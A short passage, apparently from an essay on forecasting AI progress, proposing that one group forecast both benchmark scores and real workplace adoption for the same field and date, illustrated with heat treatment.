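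To separate these effects, someone would have to ask one fixed group for two forecasts about each field, one about a test and one about work, both for the same date. For heat treatment, one forecast might be that an AI system will get 95 per cent of a set of cooling problems right by the end of 2028, and the other that a tenth of firms will by then let an AI system plan jobs without an engineer checking each plan. The pattern would be real if, in many fields, the test forecasts came true early and the work forecasts came true late.
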